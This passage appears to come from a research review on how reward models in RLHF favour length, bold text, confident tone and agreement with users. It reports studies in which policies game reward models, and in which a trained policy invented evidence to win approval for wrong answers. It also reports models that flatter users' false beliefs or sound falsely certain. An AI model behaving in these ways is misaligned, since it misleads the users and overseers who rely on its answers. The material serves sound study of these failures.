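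In a 2023 study using small models with 7 billion parameters, Singhal and colleagues traced the preference for longer responses from the data to the reward model's scores and then to the policy. For each of the three datasets, they trained a reward model and then a policy, starting from a model already fine-tuned to follow instructions.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer is the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
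| Correlation between score and length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the policy's reward gain that came from length | 98% | 47% | 73% |
| Win rate over the starting model: learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model: reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate over the starting model: longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

WebGPT's raters had the weakest preference for longer answers, yet the reward model trained on their choices had the strongest correlation between score and length. The correlation measures how closely the score follows length, not how many points each extra word adds, so the reward model didn't necessarily exaggerate the raters' preference. A reward model that had learned only to add a tiny bonus for each word would have a correlation of 1.

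The WebGPT reward model seems to have relied mostly on length. It predicted 61.5% of raters' choices, not much better than always picking the longer answer. When researchers balanced the training pairs so that longer answers no longer won more often, accuracy fell to 52.6%, though balancing also removed some of the data. They also tracked the gap between the model's scores for the two answers in each pair during training. On most pairs the gap stayed near zero, and where it was large, it usually favoured the longer answer. This was true even of most pairs the model got badly wrong, so the model had learned the raters' tendency to prefer longer answers and applied it strongly even to pairs where they had chosen the shorter one.

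To measure how much of the policy's gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and compared scores within each band before and after training. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. The average score rose by 0.82 points overall, but by only 0.02 within bands. The table's figure of 98% for the share due to length is rough, because few answers from before and after training were of similar length. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, length accounted for 85% of the gain on WebGPT, 44% on Stack Exchange and 81% on RLCD.

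The researchers then removed the reward model altogether. In its place they put a formula that depended only on an answer's length $\ell$ and a target $L$:

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\ell}{L} - 1\right|$$

A policy trained on this formula did about as well against the starting model as one trained on the learned reward. The judges were language models simulating human preferences, and they may have favoured length themselves, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 word-pieces, compared with 118 for the policy trained on length, yet the judges preferred the trained policy's answers more often. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to fill the extra space with description. Without the penalty, the policy's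 win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

The experiment therefore shows that training with these reward models improved the policy little beyond what rewarding a target length could achieve, at least by the measure researchers then used to report progress. It doesn't show that length alone determines what people or simulated judges prefer.

### Bold text and lists

Formatting allows a cleaner test, because a researcher can remove it without changing the words. Zhang and colleagues removed features such as bold text from answers and checked which version of each answer scored higher, using 200 pairs per feature. A judge unaffected by formatting should favour each version about half the time.

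GPT-4 Turbo favoured the version with the feature in 76% to 90% of pairs, depending on the feature. Reward models' preferences varied more between features. FsfairX, trained on a large mixture of public preference data, scored the bold version higher in 95.5% of pairs and the version with a list higher in 68.5%, but the version with emojis higher in only 15%. These preferences broadly matched the features that were more common among preferred answers in its training data. ArmoRM, which combines separate ratings of several qualities, was neutral on lists and gave lower scores to versions with links, but favoured bold text 98% of the time.

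These percentages reflect only which version scored higher, so a bonus of a hundredth of a point could produce a win rate near 100%. A bonus that small would hardly matter for predicting a rater's choice between two very different answers, but it could matter a good deal in best-of-$n$, which may have to pick among answers that are otherwise equally good. Zhang and colleagues did not show the stripped pairs to people. A later section covers an experiment that compares people with reward models on such pairs.

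They tested how much biased data it takes to create a preference for a format such as lists or bold text. They started with about 71,600 pairs, removed those containing the format, and trained a reward model on the rest. The model favoured lists in 51% of the test pairs. They then added pairs in which the version with a list always won. Adding pairs equal to 0.14% of the data raised the figure to 71.5%, and adding 0.7%, or about 500 pairs, raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised it from 57.5% to 88%.

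So little data was enough partly because the cleaned dataset contained no pairs in which a list or bold text lost. Ordinary data would include counterexamples that weaken the effect, but a preference shared by a few careless raters could still influence the score if the feature was rare in everyone else's comparisons. Zhang and colleagues also trained a Llama 3 chatbot on its own answers as ranked by these reward models, and it used bold text and lists more than before, even with the reward model trained on the cleaned data.

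### Reward models that penalise length

By 2026, some of the best reward models showed the opposite preference on school mathematics. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had a language model attempt each problem 100 times, then took one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). They had the same model lengthen the correct solution by explaining each step more, which raised its average to 477 words. The table shows how often each of five reward models scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

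| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa did no better than chance when the two solutions were about equally long, so its 84% accuracy on verbose solutions must come from their length or something correlated with it, rather than from mathematical skill. The four newer reward models were much better at recognising the correct solution, but lost part of that advantage when it was wordy. AllenAI-Llama-8B ranked a short wrong solution above a long correct one in 44% of cases.

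Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for verbosity. If that is right, the scores reflect both what raters like and how developers selected or filtered the labels. The newer reward models also don't directly model the task, since the length of a correct solution should not make a wrong one look better.

It is less certain that the newer scores differ from what raters would choose on these problems. Fein and colleagues didn't ask people to compare the solutions, and many people might find 477 words tiresome for a school maths problem. The rewriting may also have introduced mistakes. The penalty doesn't apply to length in general. On RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, Skywork-Llama-8B's scores still correlated positively with length, at 0.27, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. That correlation may partly reflect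 longer answers being better.

### Whether preferring length is a bias

Longer answers often contain more information, so raters who choose them may be choosing well. Hu and colleagues argue for this by splitting an answer's appeal into "desirability", which covers qualities such as correctness and consistency, and "information mass", which is the amount of information in the answer. They estimate information mass with a measure of entropy, and it tends to grow with length.

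Tests with GPT-4 as judge are evidence against a preference for length alone. An answer pasted three times in a row lost to the original more often than it won, and so did answers full of broad, unrelated detail. GPT-4's own answers of about 150 words won 21% of the time against ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words. The win rate was 71% for answers of about 700 words and 67% for those of about 900.

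The human participants' choices depended partly on the length of the competing answer. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones 62% of the time, but beat answers from the same length range only 56% of the time. For concise answers, matching the length raised the win rate from 11% to 30%. People therefore liked the detailed answers partly for qualities that any answer of that length would have, and partly for other qualities.

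These results make it unlikely that the judges were just counting words. They don't show that the judges were right to want more, because Hu and colleagues define the better answer as the one the annotator prefers. In the earlier example, too, a bias towards length and a real need for detail led to exactly the same choices. LMSYS acknowledges that style control has this limit. An answer that works through a problem step by step is longer and may also be more likely to be right, so adjusting for length can discount real quality.

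In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to rate deliberately flawed answers. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, answers with factual errors sometimes got better ratings than answers that were too brief or had grammatical mistakes. Raters who preferred the factually wrong answers were wrong by any standard that puts accuracy first, unless the brief answers were too short to be useful.

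Fein and colleagues set a narrow standard of this kind. Verbosity alone should not cause a reward model to prefer an incorrect answer, but its scores may still depend on length in other cases. A fair test has to vary length while holding correctness fixed, as theirs does. But they lengthened only the correct solutions, so a reward model that simply favors longer answers appears accurate, as DeBERTa did. Lengthening the incorrect solutions as well would reveal this bias. Having raters judge the same pairs would then show whether the reward model learned the preference from people or acquired it some other way.

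For questions without a checkable answer, a test would also have to hold the information fixed, which is harder. Extra words always repeat, explain or digress, and a reader may reasonably care which. Bold text is easier to isolate, but it may help a reader find the main point. To separate that benefit from a liking for how the answer looks, researchers would have to measure how useful the answer is to readers, for instance how quickly and how well they can act on it, as well as which version they pick.

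## Confident tone

Confidence is harder to separate from quality than length is, because people who know the answer tend to sound sure of it. Someone who knows the capital of Mauritania will name it, and someone who doesn't will say "maybe". A rater who can't check either answer may do reasonably well by choosing the more confident one. This fails when a confident answer is wrong, and raters are bad at noticing when that happens.

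### Errors that raters miss

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to vary the tone of AI answers. One told the model to answer cautiously, as if the topic were unfamiliar, and another to answer assertively and persuasively, as if it knew the topic well. Two more varied the complexity of the language, and a baseline left the style unchanged. Five language models summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions, producing 1,500 answers. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, a second rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive and complex each answer was. The researchers then marked errors in 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

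| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistencies: crowdworkers | Inconsistencies: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

As answers became more assertive, the researchers found more factual errors and the crowdworkers reported fewer. Crowdworkers reported factual errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers but at less than a tenth of it in assertive ones, even though they had been instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The pattern was the same for inconsistencies, where an answer misstates something in the prompt, although crowdworkers could have caught those just by reading carefully. Complex language did not have this effect, and crowdworkers reported about as many factual errors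 in complex answers as in simple ones.

An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests a reason. Crowdworkers sometimes saw an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no less accurate, yet crowdworkers marked more factual errors in them, even though they were told to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first, which then affects their other judgments. In that experiment, factual errors also lowered the overall ratings much less than refusals did.

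The exact percentages are less certain than the pattern. If the researchers spread their 300 answers evenly over the five styles, each of their rates comes from about 60 answers, and the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three answers. They also knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. The crowdworkers' rates may be too low because of how the researchers combined their verdicts. The first experiment used the majority verdict of four people and counted a tie as half an error, and the second was similar. If each person independently caught 30% of the errors, the combined verdicts would register only about 22%. But this way of combining verdicts can't explain why crowdworkers reported fewer errors where the researchers found more.

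Rated assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. It is unclear whether people approve of an assertive tone or perceive good answers as assertive. The instruction to be cautious could also make an answer worse, giving readers good reason to rate it lower whatever its tone. One model following this instruction was asked about sloe gin. It said it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead.

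### How much raters dislike hedging

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues searched four preference datasets, including WebGPT and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, for hedges such as "I'm not sure" and expressions of certainty such as "I'm certain". Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones.

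Raters did not favour expressions of certainty either. These were slightly more common in rejected texts, and plain texts won 9% more often against texts that contained them. Raters in these datasets seem to penalise doubt without rewarding emphasis. The effect is small, and some of it may reflect other faults in the hedged texts. At least one of the datasets is synthetic, judging by its name, so some of the choices in it may not come from a person.

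Readers treat a plain statement as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people trivia questions about obscure capitals, each with only the first words of an AI agent's reply. They asked whether people would rely on the agent or look the answer up. People relied on the agent 89% of the time when it expressed certainty, 86% when it began with a plain statement, and 10% when it hedged. A policy can therefore sound confident just by leaving out hedges.

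Raters may be right to penalise doubt. When the researchers asked nine chatbots to express their confidence on multiple-choice questions, 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were correct, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. A rater who can't check the answers would probably do better than chance by picking the confident one. But this works only as long as hedged answers are more likely to be wrong, and a policy that learns to avoid hedging will stop providing that information.

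In another version of the capitals game, people saw the agent's full answers and found out after each round whether they had made the right decision. When the agent hedged only its wrong answers, they decided correctly 97% of the time. A different group played with an agent that sounded certain about five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. They decided correctly in 76% of those rounds and in only 86% of the later rounds, even though the agent's tone was accurate again by then.

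### What the score does with doubt

Zhou and colleagues also tested a DeBERTa reward model that OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had trained on the same four datasets. Fein and colleagues later used this model in their length experiment. Zhou's team gave it questions about capitals, followed by the start of an answer, such as "I think it's", with no capital named. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

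The scores are in the same order as the raters' preferences, with plain text first and hedges last, but the differences are much larger. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap of 5.9 points between plain and hedged openings means that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time, whereas in the datasets hedged texts lost only slightly more often than they won. The gap may be this large because the test used unfinished sentences, which raters are unlikely to have compared.

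In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of complete answers from RewardBench, a standard test in which one answer in each pair counts as better. They added a confidence rating to the end of each answer, chosen at random so that it contained no information about quality. Before each question, they included a standing instruction to end answers with a rating from 0 to 10.

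When two copies of the same answer differed only in this confidence rating, the reward models consistently favoured the copy rated 7 to 10 over the one rated 0 to 3, whether the answer was the better or the worse one in its original pair. Favouring high confidence is reasonable only when the answer is good. When the better answer had a low rating and the worse one a high rating, the models chose the worse answer much more often than before. Every reward model in the study had this bias to some degree, though it was weaker without the standing instruction. However, not all the "worse" answers were false. One was a brief but sensible account of how to clean and polish a car.

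Preference datasets generally contain no numerical confidence ratings, so raters can hardly have taught the models this preference directly. The reward models may have generalised from raters' dislike of verbal hedges. If so, the models are still simulating raters, but in a situation the raters never judged. Or the base model may have already learned from ordinary text that people give high numbers to good things. Nobody has tested which explanation is right, and the answer affects whether better raters would solve the problem.

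Fein and colleagues tested hedging in words, on questions with known answers in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. They wrote each answer directly ("The answer is ...") and with a hedge ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ..."). Let $C$ be a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one, and $+U$ the added uncertainty. They argue that an unbiased reward model that can do the task should give scores in this order:

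$$r(C) \;\ge\; r(C{+}U) \;\ge\; r(I{+}U) \;\ge\; r(I)$$

A correct answer should always score higher than a wrong one. Hedging should lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of a wrong one.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer (range over four tests) | Hedged correct answer beats direct wrong answer (average) | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged |
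|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27–39% | 40% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2–10% | 28% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3–24% | 53% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 6–63% | 52% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1–10% | 46% | 27.1 points |

The first two columns of percentages should be close to 100%. Instead, all five models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones overall. The only exception on an individual test was AllenAI-Llama-8B, which favoured the hedged version 63% of the time on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong answers. Hedging the correct answer reduced accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average, and three of the models then scored the wrong answer higher more often than the right one. DeBERTa's accuracy fell the least, but it was not very accurate to begin with.

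The ideal order assumes a judge that knows which answer is right. An uncertain judge has to consider the probability $p$ that an answer is correct. If hedging a correct answer costs the reader $a$, and hedging a wrong one saves the reader $b$, the direct version is better when

$$p\,a > (1-p)\,b, \qquad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

If hedging a wrong answer helps twice as much as hedging a correct answer hurts, the judge should favour the direct version only when the answer is more than two-thirds likely to be right. A reward model that followed this rule would favour hedged answers more often on questions it couldn't answer.

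AllenAI-Llama-8B roughly followed this pattern on PlausibleQA. It preferred the direct version of the correct answer 85% of the time when it had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, but only 24% of the time when it had not. On maths questions, however, it preferred the direct version more than 99% of the time in both cases, and Skywork-Llama-8B did so 100% of the time in both.

Fein and colleagues also added the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence to correct answers, and checked which label each reward model scored highest. If a model gave its highest score to "high" only on questions where it could identify the correct answer, its top-scoring label would correlate strongly with its success on the question. The correlation was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, the highest of the five models, and zero for DeBERTa. Skywork-Llama-8B's scores thus contain some information about which questions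 it can answer, despite its large penalty for verbal hedges. This information is easier to see once researchers remove the general penalty for hedging (see later section).

The researchers did not ask people to judge these pairs. Raters who knew the answer would probably forgive a hedge, so a reward model that scores a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one may penalize hedging more than they would. Raters who didn't know the answer might well make the same choice as the reward model.

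### From the score to the policy

Language models express more certainty after RLHF. Zhou and colleagues found that, in the GPT-3 family, the base model and a version fine-tuned on examples hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while the version trained with RLHF more often expressed certainty. Leng and colleagues asked models to rate their own confidence from 0 to 10. Models trained on preferences mostly gave ratings near the top, while their versions from before this training gave more varied ratings.

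Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. They call this result preliminary because the two models differ in many other ways, but it suggests that an answer can win approval without sounding so sure.

A model that states higher confidence after training may not be more overconfident, because training can also make its answers more accurate. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, ordinary reinforcement learning raised Llama 3's accuracy from 72% to 76% when it answered without showing its reasoning. Its calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.21 to 0.17. Calibration error fell in nine of the 12 comparisons that Leng and colleagues report for this model.

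The results were worse when Leng and colleagues kept the same reward model but asked the policy to rate its confidence in a quarter of the single-turn training prompts, so that the reward model scored the ratings too. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 77%, but the calibration error was 0.22. The ratings also became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one 51% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 58% after ordinary training.

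They then repeated this training with a reward model that they had adjusted to favour low ratings on worse answers, and the calibration error was 0.12. The two runs used the same prompts but different reward models, so this is good evidence that a bias in the score can make a policy overconfident. It is direct evidence only for numerical ratings. A policy's use of ordinary hedges could change for other reasons, including the fine-tuning examples that developers use before RLHF. A later section describes another cause, a penalty on length.

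### More approval without more correct answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, examined how training changes people's judgments of a policy's work. In one task, the policy read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. People judged work from the policy before and after training without knowing which version had produced it, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the known answers or a full set of program tests.

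The two reward models for question answering learned from human judgments, one from votes on Chatbot Arena and the other from people's evaluations of answers and arguments like those in the task. For programming, there were too few human evaluations to train a reward model, so the researchers wrote a rule that rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests.

This rule is also a model of raters, though a hand-written one, based on a pilot study in which people typically checked programs with two or three simple tests. The rule's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63) and higher than that of actual correctness (0.49).

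After training, people approved more answers in all three cases, by 9.4 percentage points with the Chatbot Arena reward, 6.0 with the other question-answering reward and 14.3 in programming, while correctness barely improved. People also missed errors more often. On questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training with the Chatbot Arena reward, they accepted 47% of the earlier answers and 70% of the later ones. They were often confident in these wrong judgments.

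Wen and colleagues recorded how confident people were in their verdicts, but not how confident the answers sounded. The trained question-answering policy invented or selectively quoted evidence and made consistent arguments for false conclusions. A confident tone may have helped mislead readers, but a well-argued wrong answer could mislead them without it. People had only three minutes to check an answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and ten minutes to check a program, so they might have caught more errors with more time.

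### Where the chain has gaps

Together these experiments suggest how raters' trust in a confident tone could produce a policy that misleads people. But no study followed the same raters through the whole process, from the choices used to train a reward model to their verdicts on the resulting policy's answers. The crowdworkers who overlooked errors in assertive answers did not train any of the reward models that penalised hedging. Zhou and colleagues came closest to linking raters' choices to a reward model's scores, because they analysed the datasets used to train their reward model, but it penalised hedges far more heavily than the choices in those datasets would suggest. Leng and colleagues linked a reward model's scores to a policy, but through numerical confidence ratings that raters had probably never seen.

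The question-answering experiment of Wen and colleagues is the best evidence that a reward learned from people can lead to more approval of wrong answers. The people who judged the trained policy were not the ones whose choices had trained its reward models, and they worked under different conditions. For one of the rewards, the original evaluators had no time limit. If the reward models had learned only the quirks of their own raters, the policy should not have become so much more convincing to other people. At least some of what it learned to exploit must therefore be common among readers, whether that is trust in a confident tone, a fluent argument, or a quotation that few people have time to check.

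## Agreement with the user

A reward model can judge length or tone from the answer alone. To favour agreement, it has to relate the answer to the user's beliefs, because the same answer, such as one that calls a tax cut a mistake, can agree with one user and contradict another.

Researchers call an AI sycophantic when it endorses or flatters a user's stated view at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic, so counting how often an AI agrees doesn't measure sycophancy. Researchers also have to establish whether the user was right, and much of the disagreement about how far raters are to blame for sycophancy depends on that question.

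### What raters reward

AI assistants in 2023 deferred easily to users. When Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) challenged correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27% (in Llama 2).

To find out whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's views. Each feature $\phi_i$ was 1 if the first answer had more of it, −1 if the second did, and 0 if they were level. The researchers then fitted a weight $\alpha_i$ for each feature:

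$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a score made of 23 labelled parts, so it is a small reward model that anyone can read. It correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of an answer winning, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. No feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. The effect for agreement combines two features, matching views the user states and matching views the user implies, because they couldn't be separated reliably.

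A positive weight on agreement with the user is not by itself evidence of sycophancy, because the feature includes matching the user's preferences. When a vegetarian asks for a dinner recipe, for example, a rater is right to approve of one without meat. The regression also can't distinguish agreement with a true belief from agreement with a false one.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes appropriate from inappropriate agreement with users. The team used a language model to classify whether each claim by a user was valid and to rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 examples, the model's labels for whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time. The team applied this method to Anthropic's data, votes from Chatbot Arena, and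 Community Alignment, a dataset in which people from five countries compared four answers at a time.

The table shows the share of pairs in which the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
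| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The two answers were equally agreeable in most pairs from Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and in 40% of Anthropic's. In the remaining pairs, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in the Anthropic and Chatbot Arena data and 52% in Community Alignment. An earlier study, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), also found small differences in the same direction in four datasets.

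Much of this preference is for agreeing with users who are right. The clear exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters favoured agreement most strongly on moral and interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid. Their preference for agreement was also about twice as strong when the stakes were high (16.3 points) as when they were low (7.8). In Anthropic's data, the preference was weaker when the stakes were high (2.9 points) than when they were low (12.5). Raters don't seem to share one fixed preference for agreement, at least not one that holds across different websites, instructions and subjects.

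If most users in the data are right, raters have good reason to prefer responses that agree with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out the risk that a reward model may learn from this to score agreement highly even when the user is wrong. The WebGPT reward model similarly overapplied its raters' preference for length. A reward model's sycophantic scores are therefore weak evidence that its raters were sycophantic to the same degree.

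### Persuasive support for a false belief

Sharma and colleagues also tested cases in which the user was wrong. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that sugar makes children hyperactive, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. A language model then wrote one paragraph that argued convincingly for the misconception and another that refuted it.

Five crowdworkers judged each pair without looking anything up. They tended to choose the refutation, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. The researchers measured difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each misconception being true. None of the crowdworkers was the user who held the belief, so when they chose the false paragraph, its argument had presumably persuaded them. Pleasure at being agreed with could have influenced them only if they happened to share the belief.

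The researchers gave the same kinds of answers to the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. Anthropic had trained the reward model on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. It usually scored the refutation higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false paragraph higher 45% of the time. When the correction was only a short sentence such as "I don't think that's right", the false paragraph scored higher 95% of the time.

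The 95% figure is weak evidence about agreement, since it compares a full paragraph with a single sentence, and many reward models favour length and detail. The 45% figure is more interesting, but the comparison was uneven. The researchers used another reward model to help choose each false paragraph from 4,096 attempts, and describe no such selection for the refutations. They also acknowledge that some of the misconceptions may be true. The 45% is best read as a measure of how the reward model handled unusually persuasive falsehoods, which a policy trained hard against that model might learn to write.

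Best-of-n sampling had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues drew up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. As $n$ grew, feedback on an argument depended more on whether the user had claimed to like it. But the selected answers deferred less to the user's guesses on factual questions and less often repeated a user's mistake about who had written a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, sycophancy about arguments and poems increased. Some sycophancy was already present when this training began, so earlier stages must have contributed too.

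In another version of the test, the researchers added an exchange before the conversation in which the user asks for accuracy regardless of the user's opinions and the assistant agrees. The same reward model then selected consistently less sycophantic answers. It must already have been able to recognise more truthful answers to some extent, but it gave truthfulness less weight without the request. A model of raters would behave this way if it had learned that people who ask for the truth like to get it, but so would a model of the task if the task includes following the user's instructions.

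In a harder test, the researchers instructed a model to deceive and drew 4,096 answers from it for each of the hardest misconceptions. An ideal selector, which picks a truthful answer whenever there is one, still ended up with a sycophantic answer for about 25% of these misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model selected a sycophantic answer for about 75%. It therefore missed a truthful answer in about two-thirds of the cases where one existed, though there may have been only a few among the thousands. Across all the misconceptions, the answers it selected were still more truthful than the deceptive model's usual output.

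In an online summary of *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, the researchers concluded that the reward model was "to some extent, modeling the flaws in human judgments". This is a fair reading of the results for the hardest misconceptions, where raters also became less reliable, but it doesn't explain why optimisation increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

### When optimisation increases agreement

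In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out what determines the direction. In one of their examples, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." The correct answer is no. Let $A(y)$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them, and let $p$ be the starting model's probability of agreeing.

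As before, the ideal policy $\pi^*$ weights each of the starting model $\pi_0$'s answers by $w(y) = e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$ and divides by the average weight $Z$. Its rate of agreement is therefore the starting model's average of $A \cdot w$, divided by $Z$. Subtracting the original rate gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(A,\, w)}{Z}$$

The covariance is positive if agreeing answers tend to have larger weights than correcting ones. Since $A$ is either 0 or 1, the right-hand side can also be written as

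$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average weight of the agreeing answers and $m_0$ that of the correcting ones. Training increases agreement exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero if the starting model nearly always corrects the user, and Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its knowledge is largely protected. That holds for mild optimisation. But at $\beta = 0.05$, a one-point lead in score multiplies an answer's relative odds by about 485 million, which would overwhelm almost any initial reluctance to agree.

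When $\beta$ is large, optimisation is weak and the weight is approximately $1 + r/\beta$. The change in agreement is then about $p(1-p)\,\Delta/\beta$, where $\Delta$ is the average score of answers that agree with the user minus the average score of answers that correct the user. Agreement therefore rises if $\Delta$ is positive and falls if it is negative.

Shapira and colleagues trace this gap back to the raters with what they call the mixed-pair bias statistic. Draw one agreeing answer $y_1$ and one correcting answer $y_0$ from the starting model, take the log-odds that a rater picks the agreeing one, and average over all such pairs:

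$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0)}{P(y_0 \text{ beats } y_1)}\right]$$

If the reward model fits the raters perfectly, the log-odds for each pair equal $r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)$. The average of these differences is the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting ones, so $B = \Delta$. If raters favour agreement by this measure, agreeing answers score higher on average, and weak optimisation makes the policy more sycophantic.

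Without a perfect fit, $B$ and the gap can differ, and Shapira and colleagues give an example in which $B$ is positive but the gap is negative. They also prove how large $B$ must be to rule this out. If every probability on the mixed pairs lies between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, any $B$ above 0.22 guarantees a gap in favour of agreement. $B$ would exceed that threshold if raters chose the agreeing answer 56% of the time on every mixed pair.

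### Why a majority for agreement is not enough

Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap need not favour agreement even when raters choose the agreeing answer in most mixed pairs, however large the majority. The statistic averages log-odds, which have no lower limit, so a few agreeing answers that raters strongly reject can outweigh many that they narrowly prefer.

Suppose that all corrections are equally good and that nine out of ten agreeing answers are mild, so that raters choose each of these over a correction 60% of the time. The tenth is absurd, and raters choose it only 1% of the time. They then pick the agreeing answer in 54% of mixed comparisons, but the average log-odds are

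$$0.9 \times 0.41 \;-\; 0.1 \times 4.60 \;\approx\; -0.09$$

Agreeing answers score lower on average, so very weak optimisation would slightly reduce agreement.

Stronger optimisation reverses this. If the starting model agrees half the time, the ideal policy at $\beta = 1$ agrees 57% of the time, and at $\beta = 0.05$ the odds in favour of agreement are about 3,000 to one. The absurd answers lower the average score of the agreeing group, but a policy that concentrates on the highest scores almost never produces them, and among the highest-scoring answers the mild agreeing ones beat the corrections. So a majority for agreement may predict what a heavily optimised policy does, even though it doesn't determine whether agreeing answers score higher on average.

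The reversal can also favour truthful answers. Shapira and colleagues describe a case in which most corrections score poorly but a few score extremely well. Weak optimisation then increases agreement, while strong optimisation selects the high-scoring corrections. To predict which will happen, developers need to compare the best-scoring agreeing and correcting answers as well as the average scores.

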